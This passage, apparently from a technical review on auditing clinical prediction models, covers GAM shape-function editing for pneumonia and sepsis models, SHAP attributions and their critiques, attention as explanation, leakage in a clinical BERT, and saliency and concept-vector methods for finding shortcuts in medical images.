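| Wrong sign | A history of chest pain lowers the risk | These patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care |
| Jump | The risk rises suddenly at 67 and again at 86 | Retirement and changes in insurance at 67; different treatment of the very old, or chance, at 86 |
| Fall where data are sparse | The risk drops after age 100 | Overfitting to very few patients |
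| Effect of a missing value | The risk is lower if nobody measured blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function | Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy |
| Gap in the data | The curve is flat for heart rates from 40 to 120 | No patient has a recorded value in this range, because the data store normal rates as 0 |

The gap in heart rates could cause errors when the model is used at another hospital. In the training data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant "normal or not measured". At a hospital that records a normal rate as 80, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any training patients.

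Jumps at round numbers deserve particular attention because they almost always come from human behaviour or policy, according to *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022). Suppose the risk without treatment is about 10% on either side of a laboratory threshold, and doctors treat only patients above it. If treatment halves the risk, the curve falls to 5% at the threshold, and the patients who need treatment appear safer than untreated patients just below it. *Hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions*, a trade-press report on research by Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues from 2025, recommends models that expose such effects and adjust for them. The researchers' software can search for jumps and for places where a curve changes direction, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms.

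Where data are sparse, the auditor needs to know how uncertain the curve is. Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars from the variation between them. The bars were fairly narrow around 67 but wide from 86 upwards, so the second jump may be an artefact. Repeated training is slow, but *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified form of boosting to derive confidence intervals for each curve in time that does not grow with the number of patients. Such intervals help to identify chance patterns, but a fault that affects thousands of records can produce a narrow interval around a harmful value.

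The shape of a curve also depends on the algorithm used to train the GAM. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate GAMs can learn different or even contradictory curves from the same data, and that models using only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare subgroups unfairly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that smoothing may remove a real jump from a curve, such as the one around retirement age. An auditor can train a second GAM with a different algorithm and treat any curve that changes substantially as uncertain.

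Clinicians can usually think of a cause, but a plausible cause still needs testing. Caruana and colleagues thought overfitting was the most likely explanation for the fall in predicted risk after age 100, though they also mentioned people whose genes help them reach old age. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggested that patients might receive more aggressive care once they reach 100. Each explanation would justify a different correction, and the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

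### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat outside hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system with readable rules learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

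The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), they reasoned that people with asthma notice breathing problems early and get care sooner, and that hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This treatment was apparently so effective that they died less often than the average patient.

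The records show how many patients died under the care they received, but an admission decision requires the risk if the patient goes home. Suppose 100 patients with asthma all go to intensive care and 8 die, but 20 would have died at home. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a risk of 8%, and a test on other patients from the same hospitals confirms it. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, another 100 such patients would miss intensive care, and 20 of them would die.

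Caruana points out that the original prediction would suit an insurance company, which needs to know how many patients will die under current care. Admission decisions need a corrected prediction, but the correction makes the model fit the records less well, so accuracy on those records can't show whether the correction is right.

The project's researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. Although they also knew of ways to repair the networks, they could not find out what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. The later GAM supported their caution by showing that chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower risk, two patterns the rule-based system had not revealed. With pairwise terms, the GAM reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for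 logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest.

### Editing the pneumonia model

GAM Changer is a program for correcting shape functions by hand. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a GAM trained on the same data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.853, and age was its most important feature, with scores from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties.

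Between the ages of 86 and 87, the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%. Wang and colleagues worried that patients just under 87 might miss care, so they replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line. Above age 100, the score fell to about that of patients 30 years younger. Wang and colleagues raised it to the score of patients just below 100.

The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. Two survivors changed from true negatives to false positives, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, where almost any change to a fitted model makes it look worse. The small drop in accuracy shows that the edit did little damage to the fit, but not that it improved predictions for centenarians.

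The team removed the effect of asthma by changing its score from −0.2 to 0. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the program, gives the original score. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be the average 10.9%, a score of −0.2 lowers the prediction to 9.1%. The edit restores 10.9%, which could still be too low for a patient with asthma who goes home. If nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care, the records contain little information about the risk for those sent home. Wang and colleagues accept that the score might need to be positive.

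The earlier paper had presented the same three edits as a hypothetical example. In the 2022 study, a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussion with a physician and two other researchers. The physician's agreement is therefore not an independent discovery of the faults. The earlier paper also reports that XGBoost (a boosted-tree program) and a random forest learned the same fall in risk after 100. Their AUROCs were similar, at 0.850 and 0.845, but their structure made the pattern harder to notice.

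### Editing the sepsis model

In the second case, the physician who had trained the model made the edits. The model covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, used seven measurements and 83 keywords from the reasons for their visits, and had an AUROC of 0.865. Its label was whether a child was treated for sepsis, although the paper describes the temperature curve as showing the risk of dying from sepsis. Treatment is a proxy label, so a curve may fall because doctors delayed treatment rather than because the children were healthier.

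The temperature curve had such a dip between 103 and 104°F. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have waited to see whether drugs reduced the fever, which would have pushed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip. The physician also replaced an unexplained peak near 96°F with a straight line, and made the risk rise steadily between 104 and 105.5°F, where the curve had several small dips. Without that last change, a child whose temperature fell in one of those dips might not have triggered an alert.

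The predicted risk fell when a child's systolic blood pressure was more than 15 below normal for their age, although very low pressure is a sign of severe sepsis. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings more than 20 below normal, and most of these were probably measurement errors. The physician set the score to 0.38 for all readings more than 15 below normal. This may cause false alarms when a reading is wrong, but the physician considered a missed case of sepsis worse. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false positives the greater danger.

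The editing method also mattered. For high breathing rates, the physician used isotonic regression, which produces a curve that fits the original as closely as possible without ever falling as the rate rises. This kept a plateau at moderately raised rates that a straight line would have removed. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

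Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital and monitor it there. The study shows that a physician could find and change suspicious patterns, but it contains no evidence about the effect on patients.

### Editing, retraining or deleting the feature

Deleting the asthma column and training again looks simpler, but other columns can take over its effect. The pneumonia data also recorded wheezing. Suppose asthma has a weight of −0.8, and that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of those who don't. If asthma is the only column removed, the weight for wheezing falls by about

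0.8 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.44

The result is exact for linear regression with these two features and approximate for logistic regression. The model now predicts odds about a third lower for patients who wheeze but don't have asthma, although they never received the special care that created the pattern. Deleting the variable has spread the error to new patients and made its source harder to see. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such variables in the data and editing the trained model.

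Editing one column's weight leaves the other weights unchanged, so no other column takes over its effect. But the edit removes only that column's contribution. In the example with three identical columns, setting the hospital code's weight to zero would leave 1.7 of the 2.6 in place. The auditor also has to edit the weights of related columns, or check that their contributions are clinically reasonable.

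Retraining with a constraint, such as a rule that asthma must not lower the risk, has the same weakness as deletion. Low predictions still fit these patients' records, and the model can produce them by using wheezing instead. Constraints work better against chance patterns. If the dips in risk at high temperatures come from a few unusual children, a rule that risk must rise with fever removes the dips, and there is no consistent effect for the model to relearn from other columns.

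Another remedy is to add the missing information. Weld and Bansal suggest a column for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. After retraining, that column might account for the better care, and asthma itself might then raise the predicted risk. For this to work, the data must include enough patients with asthma who hadn't seen a specialist. The new information must also be available when a doctor decides whether to admit the patient. A record of admission to intensive care would explain the pattern more directly, but it doesn't exist yet at that point.

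### Objections from data scientists

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, four of them from finance, to try the program on a model of loan repayment. They liked it and rated its ease of use 6.14 out of 7 on average, but disagreed about when to edit a model. One considered it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want" instead of letting the model learn from the data.

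Their own edits illustrate the second concern. In the loan model, applicants with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people might have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. A third wanted to consult finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed it.

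The objection to manual editing also applies to repeated retraining. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the expected curve has made a choice by hand, and the final model contains no record of that choice. GAM Changer records each edit with a time and a written reason. The user can reverse any edit and must confirm them all before saving the model. It also recalculates performance after each change, for all patients, for the selected ones or for a subgroup such as women. The figures for smaller groups are important because the edit for people over 100 barely changed the overall accuracy.

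Another panel compares the patients affected by an edit with the rest. For the edit above age 100, it showed that a disproportionate number of those affected were women, who live longer on average. Wang and colleagues concede that none of these safeguards can stop a user from overfitting the model, adding a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions.

### Additive models in recent clinical studies

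*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a method that learns an additive model from data as a table of points, so that a doctor can add up a patient's score at the bedside without software. It argues that this is more transparent than an EBM, whose curves still require a computer. The table is easy to audit, but a score built from thresholds always has jumps. If a patient gets two extra points on turning 65, the auditor can't tell from the table whether the risk really changes at that age or the jump is there only because the method uses thresholds.

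*Accuracy is not enough* compared an EBM with four other models for sepsis in the emergency department. Sensitivity and AUROC rose significantly after the researchers balanced the data with SMOTE-NC, a version of SMOTE that also handles categorical variables. Such gains need to be confirmed on test patients with the original proportion of sepsis cases. Balancing can also make a curve look better supported than it is, because artificial patients can fill a region with few real ones.

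*Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* applies the same kind of model to measurements of chemicals in blood platelets, and argues that interpretable models may face fewer regulatory obstacles. But reading a curve helps only if the reader knows roughly what it should look like. A physician can recognise that low blood pressure should not make sepsis less likely, but may have no expectation for a little-studied platelet chemical and so would not notice a curve with the wrong sign.

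## Attributing a prediction to its inputs in tabular and text models

In an additive model, an auditor can read off how much each feature adds to a patient's log-odds. Boosted trees and language models combine their inputs in ways that a separate curve for each feature can't describe, so the auditor has to calculate the contributions. The most common method is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

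### Shapley values and SHAP

The rule is the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. For one patient, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S have the patient's values and the other inputs vary as they do in a reference population. With M inputs, the attribution for input i is

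φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. This is the same as adding the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when input i is added.

Suppose a sepsis model has two yes/no inputs, a high lactate result and an order for antibiotics. The log-odds are −3 with neither, −1 with high lactate alone, −2 with antibiotics alone and 1 with both. In the reference population, half of the patients have each input, and the two are independent. For a patient who has both, v takes these values:

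| Inputs set to the patient's values | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −1.25 |
| High lactate | 0 |
| Antibiotics | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Lactate raises the average log-odds by 1.25 if it is added first and by 1.5 if it is added after antibiotics. Its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 1.375. The same calculation gives 0.875 for antibiotics. The two SHAP values sum to 2.25, the difference between this patient's log-odds and the average.

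*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions that only this division of the total meets. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, an input that never contributes gets none, and when two games are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the separate games. The proof assumes that v has already been chosen, but most disputes about SHAP are about how to choose it.

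An exact calculation needs every possible set of inputs, more than a billion for 30 inputs, so most software samples the sets. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast method that gives exact values.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a much simpler formula for linear models, in which an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. For a logistic regression with independent inputs, this holds on the log-odds scale. Suppose a cue has a weight of 2.6, like the scanner in the two-hospital example, and 20% of patients have it. When the cue is present, it contributes 2.6 × (1 − 0.2), or about 2.1. When it is absent, it contributes 2.6 × (0 − 0.2), or about −0.5, because the patient's log-odds are lower than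 they would be with an average value.

### From single patients to a ranking

Analysts usually rank features across all patients by their average absolute SHAP value. For this cue the average is 0.2 × 2.08 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.83. This average gives more weight to common features, as the importance scores of additive models do. It would fall to 0.05 if only 1% of patients had the cue.

Lundberg and colleagues therefore also plot a dot for each patient. In their model of deaths over 20 years, trained on 14,407 Americans and 79 features, many medical tests had long tails of large attributions, so a test with a low average attribution could still matter a great deal for a few people. An auditor looking for confident errors should begin with those tails.

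A low average also doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP values are zero everywhere in the data. This is possible because v includes outputs for input combinations that never occur, and those outputs can cancel the feature's effect. The paper proves that if you shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, a small average does justify dropping the feature.

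### Comparing errors and groups

To find what drives confident errors, the auditor can take patients outside the training data with a predicted probability above 0.9 and compare those who had the disease with those who didn't. Suppose 30% of the patients with the disease have the cue, compared with 90% of those without it. The cue's average contribution is then 0.26 among the correct predictions and 1.82 among the errors. The auditor keeps the sign of each contribution when averaging, because a cue that lowers the predicted risk can't explain a false alarm.

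The auditor should compare confident errors with correct predictions that have similar predicted probabilities. Patients with very high predictions have above-average attributions for almost every feature that raises risk, so a comparison with all correct predictions would make sound features look suspicious. With hundreds of features, some attributions will differ between the two groups by chance, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on other patients.

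The same averages can explain a difference between patient groups. On the log-odds scale, the differences in average attribution add up to the difference in average prediction, so an auditor can see, for instance, how much of a gap in predicted cost comes from past spending. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) builds an "Equal Treatment Inspector" on Shapley values and tests it on US census data. A simple version trains a classifier to predict a person's group from the attributions alone. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the attributions differ between the groups.

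A model's attributions can look the same in two groups of patients even when its predictions are less accurate in one of them. In the earlier example, a clinical sign had a shared weight of 1.7 although it meant lower severity in a tenth of patients. Its attributions look the same in both groups because the model uses one weight for everyone. A prediction's SHAP values contain no information about what happened to the patient.

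Lundberg and colleagues address this by attributing the model's loss, instead of its prediction, to the inputs. In the example, the sign would reduce the loss for most patients and increase it for the minority. They tested the method on a model that predicts how long operations take, which they trained on one year of data and ran on the next three. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap wasn't visible in the overall error, but its start was clear in the loss attributed to room 6. The method also exposed a real fault in the hospital's records that had temporarily affected the general anaesthesia feature. Like any check against recorded outcomes, the method can't find an error that all those outcomes share.

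### Choices that change the answer

A SHAP value depends on the reference population. The cue with a weight of 2.6 contributes 2.1 if 20% of the reference patients have it, 1.3 if half do and nothing if all do. At hospital C in the two-hospital example, every scan came from the misleading scanner and every prediction was 2.6 too high in log-odds. An auditor who used C's own patients as the reference would attribute nothing to the scanner. The training population is a better reference here because it includes patients without the cue.

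When inputs are correlated, the credit each one gets can depend on how the software varies the others. The interventional approach fixes one input at the patient's value and varies the others as if they were unrelated to it. The observational approach varies them only as they vary among patients who share that value. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in a linear model of death within five years, based on 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so the interventional approach gave BMI no credit. The observational approach did give it credit, because BMI is correlated with inputs that the model used.

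Kumar and colleagues call this choice a "catch-22". Under the observational approach, adding a duplicate column changes the attributions even if the predictions stay the same. If the sepsis model above had a second, identical antibiotics column, the total credit for antibiotics would fall from 0.875 to 0.83 and the credit for lactate would rise. The interventional approach requires running the model on impossible patients, such as someone whose BMI doesn't match their height and weight. The model wasn't trained on such patients, so its outputs for them may be meaningless. Kumar and colleagues also describe research in which a model's outputs were discriminatory for real people but fair for the artificial combinations, so its SHAP values didn't reveal the discrimination.

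Chen and colleagues reply that each approach suits a different purpose. In a loan model, changing the features that interventional values ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk far more than changing those that observational values ranked highest. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, observational values found more of those genes. An auditor who wants to know what a model uses should therefore begin with interventional values. Observational values can help show whether the model depends indirectly on an attribute the developers left out, such as race. With either method, the auditor should add up the attributions of duplicate columns, as with weights.

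For studying confident errors, it is better to explain the model's output in log-odds than in probabilities. As with spiculation in the Mayo model, the same addition to the log-odds adds fewer percentage points when the probability is already high. If the auditor explains probabilities, a cue can therefore look minor in the patients for whom the model is most confident.

### Published failures and the replies

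*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that SHAP can mislead even when it is calculated exactly. In one example, a model has two yes/no inputs, A and B. The output is 1 whenever A is "yes". When A is "no", the output is 1.5 if B is "yes" and −0.5 if B is "no". For a patient with "yes" for both, changing A alone changes the output and changing B alone does not, yet A has a SHAP value of 0 and B has a SHAP value of 0.25.

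A's SHAP value is zero because it averages two opposite effects. With all four combinations equally common, the average output is 0.75. Setting A first raises it by 0.25, to 1. Setting B first raises it to 1.25, and setting A then lowers it by 0.25, to 1. The SHAP values correctly describe how the patient's values move the average output, but they can mislead readers about which input this prediction depends on.

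Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem isn't limited to yes/no data. They propose replacing SHAP with nuSHAP, where v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the same prediction and 0 otherwise. They compared the five top-ranked features under both methods on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, but that conclusion is too strong for the smaller datasets. The disagreement is also evidence against SHAP only if one accepts the new definition of importance.

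Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence from SHAP users that points to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), an earlier critique, considers two better objections: that other definitions of v exist, and that counterexamples should come from models in practical use. It replies that the counterexamples are very numerous. But constructing many examples shows only that the failure is possible, not how often it affects trained clinical models.

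The critics have also changed their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called any tool based on Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley values and changes how to calculate them. In an audit, a large SHAP value is a good reason to investigate a feature, but a small one doesn't rule out a problem with it. Changing the input and rerunning the model is a more direct test.

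### Attention weights

Many language models average the internal representations of words using attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. Highlighting the words with the largest weights takes no extra computation and looks like an explanation of the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention shows which words a model's prediction depends on. They used several kinds of text, including hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. One network identified patients with a diabetes code and another distinguished acute from chronic anaemia. Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with two others, one based on how sensitive the output was to each word and one on how much the output changed when they deleted the word. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.38 and 0.47 on the medical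 tasks. At 0.4, two rankings disagree about the order of 30% of word pairs.

They also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged, and often found them. In a negative film review, the network's attention was mainly on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave the same prediction. In a clinical note, attention could likewise be moved from a highlighted word to another without changing the prediction.

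*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) came to the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one.

The correlation between attention weights and word sensitivity depends on the network. It rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia when Jain and Wallace used a simple network that processes each word separately. In their main networks, each word's representation also contained information from the surrounding words, so the attention weight on "was" could partly reflect "waste". The debate mostly concerns these older networks, which have a single attention step. Newer language models mix information between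 words through many layers, which probably makes any one set of weights harder to interpret.

### AuditBERT-Discharge

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to look for leakage in clinical notes, then trained a second model with the suspicious words hidden. The task was to predict from the notes which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 stays at one academic medical centre, and in 438 of them the patient went home the next day.

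The researchers first filtered the notes by timestamp. Filtering can't remove every hint about discharge, because a doctor may write "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of surgery. They then trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model adapted to clinical text, and calculated SHAP values for the words in the training notes. "Discharge", "dc" and phrases about going home soon were consistently among the strongest contributors to a prediction of next-day discharge.

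Cho and colleagues masked words that had a high average SHAP value and matched their predefined list of discharge-related terms. They trained an otherwise identical model, AuditBERT, on the masked notes and tested both models on unmasked notes.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
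| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Among 1,000 such patients, about 224 would go home the next day. AuditBERT would identify 128 of them instead of 152, with 66 false alarms instead of 97. Discrimination did not improve (the AUROC fell), and Cho and colleagues present better calibration as the main gain. The Brier score reflects both, so better calibration probably explains why it was lower. Models that used only structured data, such as procedure codes and demographics, did better than either language model, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95.

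The evaluation is preliminary. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't state the size of the test set. If the test set was a fifth of the data, the drop in recall amounts to about ten patients. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with masking random words. Training on notes with any words masked might make a model more cautious, so the results can't show that the effect came from masking these particular words.

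The timestamp filter may have created part of the problem. For patients who went home after one day, the researchers kept notes from the day of surgery, which was also the day before discharge. For longer stays, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. Notes saying "home tomorrow" would then remain mostly for patients in the next-day group. The paper also describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, but if the longer stays included later notes, a phrase such as "second day after surgery" would reveal the answer too.

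A more basic limit is that SHAP only determined which words on a predefined list to mask, so the method could not remove a cue nobody had suspected, such as a surgeon's name or a heading from a standard form. The researchers also didn't test whether masking the whole list without SHAP would have worked equally well. An auditor would learn more by reading all the top-ranked words before applying any list.

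Masking words one by one also leaves clues behind. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only "tomorrow", and the remaining words still suggest that the patient is about to leave. Masking can also remove useful information, since "dc" can mean "discontinue" a drug as well as "discharge".

Cho and colleagues accept that some of the masked language may be legitimate planning. SHAP can show that a model used the word "tomorrow", but not whether it should have. The surgeon's plan is sound evidence if a hospital wants to predict how many beds will be free, but it is leakage if the hospital wants to identify, before anyone has decided, which patients are well enough to leave. The SHAP value is identical in both cases, so someone has to judge the feature using clinical evidence and the time at which the hospital needs the prediction.

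## Finding accidental cues in medical image models

A single pixel has no clinical meaning, so auditors display an image classifier's attributions as a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each part of an image by its effect on the prediction. Heatmaps helped expose the left–right markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, but they can miss a cue that covers the whole image. Comparing many heatmaps, or the internal features behind them, can reveal some cues that a single heatmap doesn't.

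### Computing a heatmap

The simplest method uses the gradient. If z is the log-odds and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

sᵢ = |∂z/∂xᵢ|

A pixel's gradient is how quickly the log-odds change as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Software can calculate it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes in the input, so it can miss a strong cue. Suppose the brightness m of a metal marker runs from 0 to 1, and a network adds 8m to the log-odds until m reaches 0.5, after which the contribution stays at 4. A marker with a brightness of 0.9 then multiplies the odds by about 55, but its gradient is zero because a slightly brighter or darker marker would have the same effect.

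Occlusion avoids this problem. The auditor blacks out one patch of the image at a time, reruns the network and records the change in the log-odds. Blacking out the marker lowers the log-odds by 4, so the marker stands out on the resulting map. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 × 16, so the map takes 196 extra runs. The training images may have contained no black squares, so part of the change can come from the square itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

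Occlusion fails when several parts of the image contain the same cue. If either of two markers is enough to add 4 to the log-odds, covering only one doesn't change the log-odds. In the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering one would leave many others.

Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are also common in medical imaging. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern. It multiplies each channel by the average gradient of the output with respect to that channel, adds up the results and keeps the positive part as its map. In ResNet50, a widely used image network, the grid has only 7 × 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so the map can't outline anything small. LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's share,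 called its relevance, among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and one neuron below supplied 75% of its input, that one receives 1.5.

### Early evidence against heatmaps

A heatmap should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed when the higher layers became random. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the image, which can look convincing because organs and tumours have edges. The result rules out only some heatmap methods, and an auditor can repeat the test on any network.

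Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with outlines that radiologists drew around ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but all seven located the findings significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes. A poor match could mean that the heatmap is inaccurate or that the network used something other than the finding, and the comparison doesn't show which.

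Neither study tested whether a heatmap helps someone discover a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks that demonstrably relied on artefacts they had planted. They tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted an artefact the network did not use.

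*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods do this. Even when a method scores well, a person looking through its maps might miss the shortcut. Later work has therefore moved away from inspecting maps one at a time, though much of it still tests shortcuts researchers already suspected.

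### Why a cue in every pixel escapes

Suppose a scanner makes the whole image slightly brighter, and a network adds 2.6 to the log-odds because of it, as in the two-hospital example. That is about 0.00005 for each of the image's 50,176 pixels. If a metal marker of 20 × 20 pixels also adds 2.6, each of its pixels contributes 0.0065, about 125 times as much. Software usually scales a heatmap's colours to the largest value, so the heatmap shows the marker but not the brightness cue, although both affect the prediction equally. Occlusion also misses the brightness cue, because covering one 16 × 16 patch removes only 0.013 of the scanner's 2.6.

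Texture cues are even harder to find. Scanners differ in noise and sharpness, which affect how neighbouring pixels differ from each other. If a network picks up this texture most strongly in the lungs, the heatmap highlights the lungs, and a radiologist will probably assume the network has found disease. The heatmap shows only where the evidence is, and the same location can contain both a shadow from pneumonia and a scanner's noise pattern.

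### Clustering and concept vectors

A cue that is easy to miss in one image can become obvious when hundreds share it. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for every image in a class, compares each pair of heatmaps and groups similar ones. A small, separate group suggests that the network handles those images unusually. A person then has to look at the images and decide whether the reason is medical.

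Clustering heatmaps works only if the cue appears in roughly the same place each time. A ruler beside a mole can lie anywhere, so the heatmaps of images with rulers have little in common. The auditor can instead use LRP to calculate the relevance of each internal channel at every position, and keep only the highest value for each channel. Images with a ruler then have similar values wherever the ruler is, because the same channels are relevant.

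Once the auditor has some examples of a cue, a concept activation vector can represent it. This is a direction in the network's activation space. The auditor collects the activations a(x) of one layer for images with and without the cue, trains a linear classifier to separate them, and uses its weights as the vector h. The score

s(x) = h · a(x)

is then high for images that probably contain the cue. The vector needs no location, so it can represent a colour cast or a change in brightness.

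The best direction for detecting a cue can differ from the direction in which the cue moves the activations. Suppose a ruler in the image raises one activation by 1 and leaves another unchanged, while image contrast affects both equally. A classifier detects the ruler best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of contrast and gives the direction (1, −1). The ruler's effect is (1, 0), which the auditor can find by subtracting the average activations for images without rulers from the average for images with them. The direction (1, −1) is better for finding more images with rulers, but (1, 0) is better for removing the ruler's effect, since a correction along (1, −1) would also change the second activation, which the ruler doesn't affect.

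A concept vector can also be used to test whether the network uses the cue. The TCAV score is the share of images with the cue for which moving the activations along h would raise the network's output for the class under study. A value of 0.5 means no consistent effect, and values near 0 or 1 suggest that the network relies on the cue. The TCAV score reflects only the direction of each change, so a tiny increase in every image gives a score of 1.0, just as a large increase would.

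### Reveal2Revise step by step

Reveal2Revise combines these methods into a cycle of finding a cue, representing it, correcting the network and testing again. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied an extended version to four collections: the ISIC 2019 skin images, 10,662 images of the digestive tract from HyperKvasir, 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 21,837 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from PTB-XL. The three image collections contain real artefacts, such as rulers and sticking plasters in the skin images and pacemakers in the X-rays.

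The team also planted an artefact in one class of each collection:

| Data | Planted artefact | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | Black circle, as from a microscope | 20% of melanomas |
| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 10% of images with disease |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| ECGs | Constant signal in the first second of one lead | 50% of records with a thickened left ventricle |

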